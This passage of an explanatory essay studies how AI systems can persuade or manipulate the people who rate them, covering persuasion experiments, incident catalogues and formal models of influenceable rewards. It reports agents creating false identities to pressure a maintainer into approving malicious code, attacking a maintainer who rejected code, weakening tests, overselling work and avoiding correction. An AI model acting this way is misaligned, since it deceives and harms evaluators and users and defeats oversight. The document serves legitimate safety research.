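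Participants also rated the chatbot's helpfulness on a five-point scale, much as users do when they press thumbs-up. The average rating for policy conversations was 4.25 under non-explicit steering and 4.24 under explicit steering. For finance it rose from 3.90 to 4.06, and for health from 2.71 to 3.16. These ratings alone would not have warned a developer that one version was trying to manipulate people. Asking whether the chatbot was balanced gave slightly more warning, since people who had discussed a policy rated it 3.70 under non-explicit steering and 3.50 under explicit steering.

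### Facts, many of them false

In a much larger study, conversations were most persuasive when they were full of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Conversations averaged nine minutes. The leading models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

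The researchers tried eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from research on political persuasion, such as reframing an issue in terms of a person's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

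Many of the extra claims were wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. In such conversations, the AI made about 22 factual claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six to seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

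The inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones. Even if no model ever gained by lying, this would be a problem for evaluators, because they would have more claims to check and more of them would be wrong.

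One of the training methods closely resembles RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

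A model's size mattered less than its training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A model's ability to persuade can therefore change considerably between updates.

Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average. This is consistent with Williams and colleagues' finding about gameable users, because a model can gain from identifying which users to mislead even if it can't tailor an argument very well.

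A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. People usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends, so a change in opinion could affect the rating even if it faded much sooner.

### Advisers with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied advice rather than political argument in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). They asked 233 people to imagine buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that probably did not exist and a cheap device with an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o.

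A neutral version of the model tried to help. A manipulative version secretly promoted one of the harmful options. It was told it would earn 100 points if the person chose that option, 50 if they chose another harmful one, and none if they chose the good one. A third version had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
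| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Purchases: found the AI helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems: found the AI helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of hidden motives | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of hidden motives | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

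The differences in harmful choices have effect sizes (Cohen's *h*) of 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for purchases with the neutral version, but that figure doesn't fit these effect sizes, while 28.3% does.

The tactics made more people suspicious without leading more of them to choose badly, which fits the results on manipulative cues. Most people still found the manipulative versions helpful. In the emotional scenarios, the version with a hidden aim led people to harmful choices more than three times as often as the neutral one, yet it received almost the same share of favourable ratings.

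The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants faced no real financial or social losses. The models also had each participant's personality scores, which an ordinary assistant would have to infer. Even so, the results show that people can give an adviser a good rating after it advises them badly, just as they can rate sycophantic answers highly.

### From paid participants to trained evaluators

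None of these experiments tested people whose job is to judge an AI. Participants in the DeepMind study and in Sabour and colleagues' study knew they were talking to an AI, and that knowledge alone did not protect them. But they had no particular reason to suspect it had a hidden aim, and few ways to check what it told them. In DeepMind's policy experiments, for example, participants could not leave the browser window to look anything up.

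The 12-point shift on a political question and the doubling in harmful purchases are not reliable estimates of how far a model could move a professional evaluator's verdict. A trained evaluator can look for errors, run code, consult a colleague or ask for a source. Evaluators also often judge something with a right answer, whereas most participants in these studies gave opinions or chose between options they had just heard of. And many evaluators read a finished answer instead of having a long conversation, which removes some of the persuasive advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

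The difficulty of checking many claims in a short time probably does carry over. Wen and colleagues' experiment had a flawed training set-up, but it still showed that evaluators with a reason to be careful can accept more wrong outputs. An evaluator with three minutes to check 22 claims must take most of them on trust.

Evaluators' prior knowledge may also matter more than their training in evaluation. The largest effects in the DeepMind study involved invented investment funds, which nobody could have known about beforehand. People judging unfamiliar technical work may be more like people assessing those funds than people with settled political views. This is a guess, since the topics differed in several other ways.

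A company cannot assume that its raters and users are equally easy to influence. In 22 of 24 comparisons, Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in India and those in the UK or the US. In the health and policy experiments, people in India were less likely to become more certain but more likely to commit money. An evaluation that works well with raters in one country could miss influence on users in another.

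### False identities and a refused approval

The models in these experiments were following instructions to persuade. In July 2026, an agent tried to deceive people outside its test without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the incident on 4 August, as Cyber Daily reported.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent was working on a cybersecurity challenge that required it to find a way through a simulated computer network. It tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look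 harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These figures do not measure how often the models pressured people, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and some targeted other AI systems or were messages to other agents working on the same challenge.

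The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some of the prompts contained mistakes that led an agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its instructions. These mistakes are only part of the explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought the scenario was fictional. AISI found no evidence that the behaviour caused harm, but said it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

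The incident is better evidence of planned influence than the training experiments, because this agent chose a person whose decision was blocking it and changed its approach when someone challenged it. The agent may have learned some of these methods in training, but it combined them for a purpose specific to its task.

### An attack on a maintainer

An earlier case involved an agent in ordinary use. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The change responded to a task labelled as a good first task for new contributors (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project required a human who understood the new code to be involved in submitting it.

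The agent then published an article attacking Shambaugh by name. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent searched for information about him, accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented some invented details as fact. He believes it was trying to shame him into accepting the code. He did not accept it, and the agent later published an apology.

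It is less certain here than in AISI's case that an agent acted on its own. AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) files the case under a heading that calls the attack alleged. The agent's anonymous operator later said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, but had neither requested the article nor read it before publication. They shared a file describing the agent's personality, which called it a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone.

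Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he cites how quickly it researched and wrote, and its 59 hours of continuous activity. But the operator could have sent it messages during that time, and nobody outside has the full logs. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

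### Was either case tampering through people?

Tampering through people requires a score that depends on what people do. In AISI's test, the agent's task was to solve the challenge, and the maintainer's approval did not count as success. It was a gate that the agent apparently hoped would bring it closer to a solution:

false identities → maintainer's opinion → approval → progress on the challenge

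Approval could therefore have been an instrumental goal, but the agent's own test score did not come from the person it tried to deceive. For the project, however, approval was an evaluation signal meant to show that the code was safe and useful, and the agent tried to obtain it for code that was neither. In that respect, the attempt had the same structure as tampering through people.

The matplotlib case is closer in one respect, because the maintainer was judging the agent's own work. Accepted changes would be a natural measure of success for an agent whose job is to improve software, but nobody has shown that the operator scored the agent on acceptances or that any developer trained it on them. The attack also came after the decision, so it could have helped the agent only by getting Shambaugh to reverse that decision or by making other maintainers more reluctant to reject its code. If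 the attack was merely retaliation, it does not fit the definition.

Neither incident is therefore a clear example of an agent corrupting its own evaluation. But they do show that agents may treat a human reviewer as an obstacle, and that some of their methods don't require access to the reviewer's computer. If a company trained a coding agent on whether reviewers accept its changes, the same conduct could directly raise the agent's training score.

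The reviewer refused in both cases, which is encouraging. But we can't infer from these two known refusals how often such pressure works, because an agent that persuaded a maintainer to approve harmless-looking code might leave only an ordinary approval as evidence.

### What the incident catalogues count

Several organisations now collect cases of agents acting against their users' wishes. None of the collections described here separately counts cases of agents pressuring people, so they cannot show how much rarer this is than direct tampering. They do allow a rough comparison of how often agents mislead people and how often they weaken checks.

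The closest comparison is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, in which the research organisation Transluce used a language model to review 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of behaviour. *Monitor evasion* means weakening or bypassing a check on the agent's work without permission, for example by deleting a failing test. *Overselling* means leading the user to believe that the work is more complete or better tested than it is.

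| Severe cases, as a share of sessions | Monitor evasion | Overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own coding sessions | 0.0% | 0.1% |

In the public dataset, severe cases of misleading the user were about as common as severe cases of weakening a check. Neither category matches the kinds of tampering exactly, because skipping a required review counts as monitor evasion even if no score depends on it, and a false report counts as overselling whether or not it wins approval. Both categories were almost absent from Transluce's own sessions, so the rates depend on who uses the agents and for what.

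Misleading reports were not much more common than weakened checks, possibly because many ways of weakening a check are just as easy for a language model as writing a misleading report. For example, a coding agent with permission to edit files can switch off a test with a single command. The comparison might look very different for an agent that handles customer complaints and can contact people but can't access the records.

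METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It scores them for *overreach*, how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope, and *deception*, what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Both appeared in 25 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from logs.

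These numbers don't measure how often such incidents happen. METR chose 18 of the incidents from its own tests because they were interesting, although it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models, so a company that publishes more will appear to have more incidents. An agent can also score highly for deception by hiding a file from its user, without trying to change anyone's verdict on its work.

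The largest collection of incidents comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. The researchers searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared on X and found 698 incidents related to *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, though more people using agents could account for some of it.

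Their classification includes "strategic deception", which covers misleading a person or another AI to achieve such a goal. This would include both an agent that deceives its evaluator and one that deceives a stranger whose opinion doesn't affect its score. A useful count would need to record whom the agent tried to influence, what that person's decision affected, and whether the agent stood to gain from it.

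How researchers find incidents also affects the comparison. Someone can discover a deleted test by reading the code months later, but a user whom an agent has misled has no reason to post a transcript. That would make influence on people look rarer than it is. News reports may have the opposite bias. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that incident databases based on news coverage favour emotional, human stories, and an attack on a named volunteer is far more likely to make the news than a test that an agent quietly switched off.

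## When is influence on an evaluator legitimate?

Suppose a coding agent is writing the checkout page for an online shop, and its score is the share of tests that its code passes. One test fails because it requires a customer who spends exactly £50 to pay for delivery, while the agent's code makes delivery free. The agent says the test is wrong and asks the developer to change it. The developer agrees, and the agent's score goes up.

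If the shop's specification requires free delivery on orders of £50 or more, the test is faulty, and changing it makes the score a better measure of whether the shop works. If the specification requires free delivery only on orders over £50, the test is sound, and changing it hides a bug. In both cases, the message affects the score through what the developer believes. As with the booking assistant's honest and dishonest messages, we can't tell from that path alone whether the agent has corrupted the evaluation. We have to check the specification, which the agent did not influence.

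An overseer who rejected every complaint of this kind would risk rejecting valid ones, because tests and answer keys contain mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, traces some apparent errors by AI models to defects in the questions or the reference solutions.

Forbidding agents to influence people would also make them worse colleagues, because influencing a teammate is sometimes part of the job. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can steer a senior teammate away from a minor problem when the main deadline is near. GPT-6 Astra passed 94% of these tests and Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 67%.

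A harder case is an AI maths tutor that a school scores on pupils' ratings of its lessons. Suppose a pupil who finds maths pointless gives it 3 out of 10 in September, but by June loves maths and gives similar lessons a 9. The tutor has raised its score by changing the person who produces it, as in user tampering, but many parents would gladly pay for that change. Consulting a specification cannot settle whether this influence is legitimate, because the school wants to know the pupil's opinion of the lessons, and the tutor has changed that opinion.

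### Which version of the person should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a model for cases like this, called a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. At time t, the world is in state sₜ and the person is in a "cognitive state" θₜ, which includes anything that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system takes an action aₜ. The transition function

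T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

gives the probability of each possible next state of the world and the person. The reward function

R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

gives the rating that the person would give this step if they were in cognitive state θ. The same step can get different ratings in different cognitive states, so the designer has to choose which ratings count. In Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, the designer's intended setting, Θ∗, made that choice. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could obtain such a setting for a real person, or that there always is one.

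In their simplest example, the world never changes and Bob has two possible cognitive states. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. He rates these actions as follows.

| | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Believing Bob | 100 | −100 |

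No course of action is best by both sets of ratings. If Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times, the totals depend on which version of Bob does the rating.

| Judged by | Always shows conspiracy theories | Always leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences (θ₀ throughout) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Current preferences (θₜ at each step) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
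| Final preferences (θ₃ throughout) | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

The system should leave Bob alone if it is judged by his initial preferences, but make him a believer if it is judged by his current or final preferences. Under current preferences, converting him is better only if the system has at least three steps, since over two steps it would earn 0 instead of 20. Under final preferences, converting him is better even in a single step, because only his preferences after conversion count.

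Using initial preferences isn't always safe either. If Bob already believes the theories when the system starts, his initial preferences favour keeping him convinced, and converting him back if he changes his mind.

A defender of current preferences might say that if the ratings are right, two good days outweigh one bad day. This assumes that one can add up ratings over time and that both versions of Bob use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that natural Bob could prevent his conversion by rating it much lower than −100, but believing Bob could then raise his own ratings to outweigh that, and this escalation has no obvious end.

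RLHF is closest to using final preferences. Raters compare answers after reading them, so any persuasion in an answer has already affected their judgment. The same is true of a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. This helps explain why training on such ratings can favour flattery and hidden errors.

Bob's ratings can also describe a case where influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would approve of the trainer but not of the conspiracy theories in Bob's case, though others would say Diana is entitled to her evening on the couch. Either way, no rule that uses only the ratings can treat the two cases differently.

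In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man also called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy. Carroll and colleagues use examples like these to compare eight possible objectives.

| Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each step | The system converts Bob if it has three steps |
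| The person as they are at the end | It converts Bob even if it has only one |
| The person as they were at the start | It keeps Bob a believer if he began as one |
| The person as they would have been without the system | It pushes Derek into poetry |
| The person at each step, provided the system does not alter how their preferences develop | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | It shows clickbait that later costs it the user's trust |
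| A version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly, and it can still push Derek into poetry |
| Every version of the person, each of whom can veto anything worse than doing nothing | It never nudges Diana |

They conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and designed to expose weaknesses, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that resolves such conflicts.

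The disputed test is an easier case than any of these examples because the agent mainly changes the developer's beliefs. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer could use the ratings a person would give if their beliefs were correct. A developer who understood the specification would change the faulty test and keep the sound one, whatever the agent had said. This method can't correct a pupil's love of maths in the same way, because that is a preference rather than a belief.

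*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should ideally account for legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and may need to ignore illegitimate ones. Telling them apart requires understanding what caused the change. Several proposed definitions of manipulation try to draw this distinction by examining how the influence works.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four properties that a definition of manipulation might include.

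A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so increases its reward during training. This is true in all the opening cases, since the coding agent gains whether the test is faulty or sound, and the tutor gains when its pupil comes to enjoy maths. A designer can use incentives to decide where to look for manipulation, but not to tell good influence from bad. A language model can also manipulate people without being rewarded for it, by imitating manipulative writing in its training data.

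Carroll and colleagues say that a system *intends* to do something if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. By this definition, an honest agent that reports a faulty test intends to change the developer's mind just as much as a dishonest one that attacks a sound test. One therefore needs to ask whether the agent intended to create a false belief. This would distinguish a lie from a misreading of the specification. A tutor, for example, could plan every lesson to make maths enjoyable without intending to deceive anyone.

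Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in an AI system, and a definition that requires it could excuse a booking assistant that misleads people because training selected that habit. Without intent, though, the definition could also cover a system that misleads someone by accident while trying things at random. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for the EU's AI law, includes intent to separate systematic patterns from chance effects.

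Many definitions of manipulation focus on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the system hides from them. Carroll and colleagues say that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. The coding agent is open about wanting the developer to change the test, whether or not the test is sound. The tutor is also open if the pupil knows that it is trying to make maths enjoyable.

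Openness doesn't protect the signal, however. A car salesperson who begs for a perfect score hides nothing, but the survey still becomes less informative. It's also unclear what a person has to know for influence to count as open. Few users understand how a chatbot makes its decisions or how its developer trained it, so a strict definition could classify nearly all AI influence as covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

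Most people ultimately care about *harm*. By one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. This definition separates the two shop cases, because removing the sound test costs the shop delivery fees, while correcting the faulty one costs it nothing it was entitled to. Applying the definition to the tutor requires knowing how the pupil would otherwise have developed and which outcome is better for the pupil, which again raises the question of whose preferences should count.

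Some researchers have tried to avoid that question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that chooses the order of maths exercises would be useless if it didn't change what students believe.

### Going around a person's reasoning

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its effect on a person's reasoning. It deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion instead gives people relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and works only if these hold up when people examine them.

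An agent is using rational persuasion if it quotes the specification accurately and shows the developer which order fails, but it is manipulating the developer if it misquotes the specification to get rid of a sound test. This verdict seems right, and it doesn't require deciding which outcomes are good. But an agent that sincerely misreads an ambiguous specification isn't manipulating anyone, even if the developer removes a sound test as a result.

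It is often hard to tell when influence bypasses someone's reasoning. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person who wants to keep someone off a plane tells them about real recent crashes. By contrast, graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may offer no new information and work mainly on the emotions, yet they aren't clearly manipulative. An AI system that makes factual claims faster than its listener can check them may only appear to be offering reasons.

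The tutor case is difficult for a different reason. A pupil can't properly assess the pleasures of maths before learning some, and usually comes to enjoy it through practice, praise and a teacher's enthusiasm rather than through argument. If we defined legitimate influence as influence by reasons alone, much ordinary teaching would count as illegitimate.

### What people want to want

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that one cannot separate welcome changes in people's preferences from unwelcome ones without knowing their *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care about how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste through their own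 exploration but resent acquiring it because a company wanted to sell them something.

If the pupil said in September, "I wish I liked maths," that meta-preference could make the tutor's influence legitimate. If the pupil had no such wish, parents and teachers would have to decide, as they already do with human tutors. In the coding example, most developers presumably want an agent to show them faulty tests but not to mislead them about sound ones.

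But developers may differ about how hard an agent should argue. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. A developer with these views might want the agent to report the conflict between the test and the specification and then stop.

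Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that can predict how an item would change a user could ask for the user's consent first. They compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it. They also reject the idea that manipulation has to be hidden, since people can know about an influence, and even how it works, without having consented to it.

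They acknowledge a weakness in their proposal, which is that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first, and the user would then consent to the rest. Meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but experiences such as a chronic illness can change them, and nobody knows how easily a recommender could. Whether a user consents can therefore depend on when one asks. Natural Bob would refuse to become a believer, but if he became one anyway, he would be glad of the change.

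Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose asking afterwards, although they add other safeguards. They use "meta-preferences" for limits on how a system may change a person. One of these, *reflective endorsement*, requires that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D measures how much the person would then prefer that things had gone differently, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. The keen pupil would endorse the tutor's lessons, but believing Bob would endorse his conversion too. On its own, this limit has the same flaw as judging by final preferences.

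Two of their other limits address this more directly. *Epistemic integrity* forbids a system to increase, on average, the factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This would rule out converting Bob with false theories and telling a developer that a sound test is faulty. *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast a system can move someone's preferences from what they would have been under some baseline. The remaining two require a system not to set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term values, and to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

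Whether a tutor's influence is acceptable can depend on the baseline. Suppose a pupil's interest in maths, on a 10-point scale, would stay at 2 without a tutor, rise to 5 with a human tutor and rise to 8 with an AI tutor. The AI tutor shifts the pupil's interest by 6 points compared with no tutor, but by only 3 compared with a human one. A limit of 4 points would therefore rule out the AI tutor if the baseline is no tutor, but allow it if the baseline is a human tutor.

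Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right baseline in education, but do not specify how large the limit should be. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention can be wrong for someone whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Another problem is that the limit restricts the amount of change but not its direction, so it might rule out an unusually inspiring tutor but allow a feed that slowly made people more gullible.

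### A false signal and a wronged person

People may object to an agent's influence on an evaluator because it makes the signal an inaccurate measure of the outcome or because it wrongs the evaluator. The two problems often occur together, as when an agent lies to a developer to get a sound test removed, but either can occur without the other.

| | The agent treats the developer fairly | The agent wrongs the developer |
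|---|---|---|
| The score becomes more accurate | It quotes the specification, and the developer corrects a faulty test | It invents a deadline to rush the developer into correcting a faulty test |
| The score becomes less accurate | It explains its honest reading of an ambiguous specification, and the developer removes a sound test | It misquotes the specification, and the developer removes a sound test |

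A signal can be wrong about the outcome even when nobody has influenced anyone. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* also describes how an automatic grader can reject a correct answer because the model wrote it in a different but equivalent mathematical form. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. After the final runs, they discovered that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they allowed for the conventions the agents had chosen. This was reasonable because the questions were ambiguous whoever answered them, even though changing an answer key to fit the agents' answers sounds suspicious.

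The attack on Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, by contrast, wronged him without corrupting the project's record of approved changes, because he still refused the agent's code. Akbulut and colleagues account for such cases by distinguishing *process harm*, which occurs whenever someone tries to subvert a person's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

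The remedies also differ. A separate set of tests that the agent cannot influence would probably expose the delivery bug after the developer removed a sound test. But if the agent had invented a deadline to get a faulty test corrected, the code would pass those separate tests, and someone would have to read the messages to discover the deception.

When an agent changes what people want, it can be unclear whether the evaluation signal is accurate. For example, Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that earns high ratings by making its user dependent on games. If the designer wants to know whether the user is satisfied now, the ratings are accurate, and the objection is that the assistant exploited the user. If the designer wants the assistant to serve the user's original preferences, the ratings are also misleading, and this is tampering through people. The designer therefore has to decide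 which preferences the ratings should measure before anyone can say whether they are corrupt.

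## Can the objective be changed so that steering people does not pay?

To stop an agent from gaining by changing people's preferences, a designer has to change what training rewards. Choosing which preferences a rating should measure is not enough. The booking assistant is a useful test case because it gets a ticket for only 70% of travellers. Of those who get a ticket, 90% give a thumbs-up. Of those who don't, 20% give a thumbs-up if the assistant admits the failure, 80% if it talks them out of the trip, and 90% if it claims success. A good objective would reward the assistant for booking more tickets but not for lying to travellers or changing what they want.

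### Judging the future by today's standard

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem of agents changing their own reward functions, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of themselves. His solution, which Everitt and colleagues call *current-reward-function optimisation*, is for the agent to predict the results of each plan and score them with the reward function it has now. When choosing at time k, it adds up

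R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

over all later times t. It therefore gains nothing directly by making the function easier to satisfy later.

If the reward function changes, the agent's later decisions will still follow the new function, and the designer has to choose whether the agent plans for this. An agent that considers future changes has a reason to prevent them, to keep its later decisions serving its present goal. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the function at first rewards rocks, this agent avoids the user who would correct it and collects rocks. An agent that ignores future changes plans as if it would always pursue its present goal. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, so it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. Ignoring changes is better if users need to be able to correct the function, while considering them helps protect the function from accidental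 changes.

If the booking assistant's reward function accurately models what the traveller wants now, talking someone out of a trip to New York no longer increases the assistant's reward, because a person who wants to go would rate an evening at home poorly. But an assistant that considers how travellers' wishes might change has an incentive to keep them from changing their minds even when they have good reason to, perhaps by not mentioning a storm warning.

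Neither version stops the assistant from lying if the reward function's information about the ticket comes from the traveller. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to calculate rewards from the agent's beliefs. The assistant has seen the booking system's error message, so it believes there is no ticket, and deceiving the traveller would not raise its reward. However, this requires interpreting the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are spread across a neural network.

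### Learning a goal without choosing it

An agent that ignores future changes accepts corrections but doesn't plan for them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that expect to learn more about their goal as they act. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success is worth 10 points if the goal is to become a banker and 1 if it is to become a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the higher-scoring goal by asking the mother.

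A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

Here R is a possible reward function and h is everything the agent has done and observed. The agent can find out which environment it is in by acting, but it cannot change which reward function goes with that environment. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

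Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker condition. A process is *unriggable* if no policy changes the reward function the agent learns on average. An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the point if its side loses instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

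An agent can also gain by avoiding information about what it should do. Armstrong and colleagues put the career example on a small grid and trained agents with Q-learning. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them and went straight to the banker's money. Because it had not asked, it still gave "banker" half the weight and expected 4.9 points. Under the correct reward function, it earned −0.1. An assistant that discourages travellers from filling in a survey would be doing much the same.

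One way to make learning uninfluenceable is *direct Bayesian learning*, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it. Suppose the booking assistant initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a traveller would really rather stay at home. It talks them out of the trip and gets a thumbs-up. If it knows that 80% of such travellers give a thumbs-up whatever they would really prefer, the rating tells it nothing and the probability stays at 50%. If the designer wrongly assumed that only 20% of those who would rather travel would do so, the probability rises to

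(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

The assistant can't discover this mistake from its data, because it never observes what travellers really prefer. The designer has to specify in advance how manipulated people give feedback.

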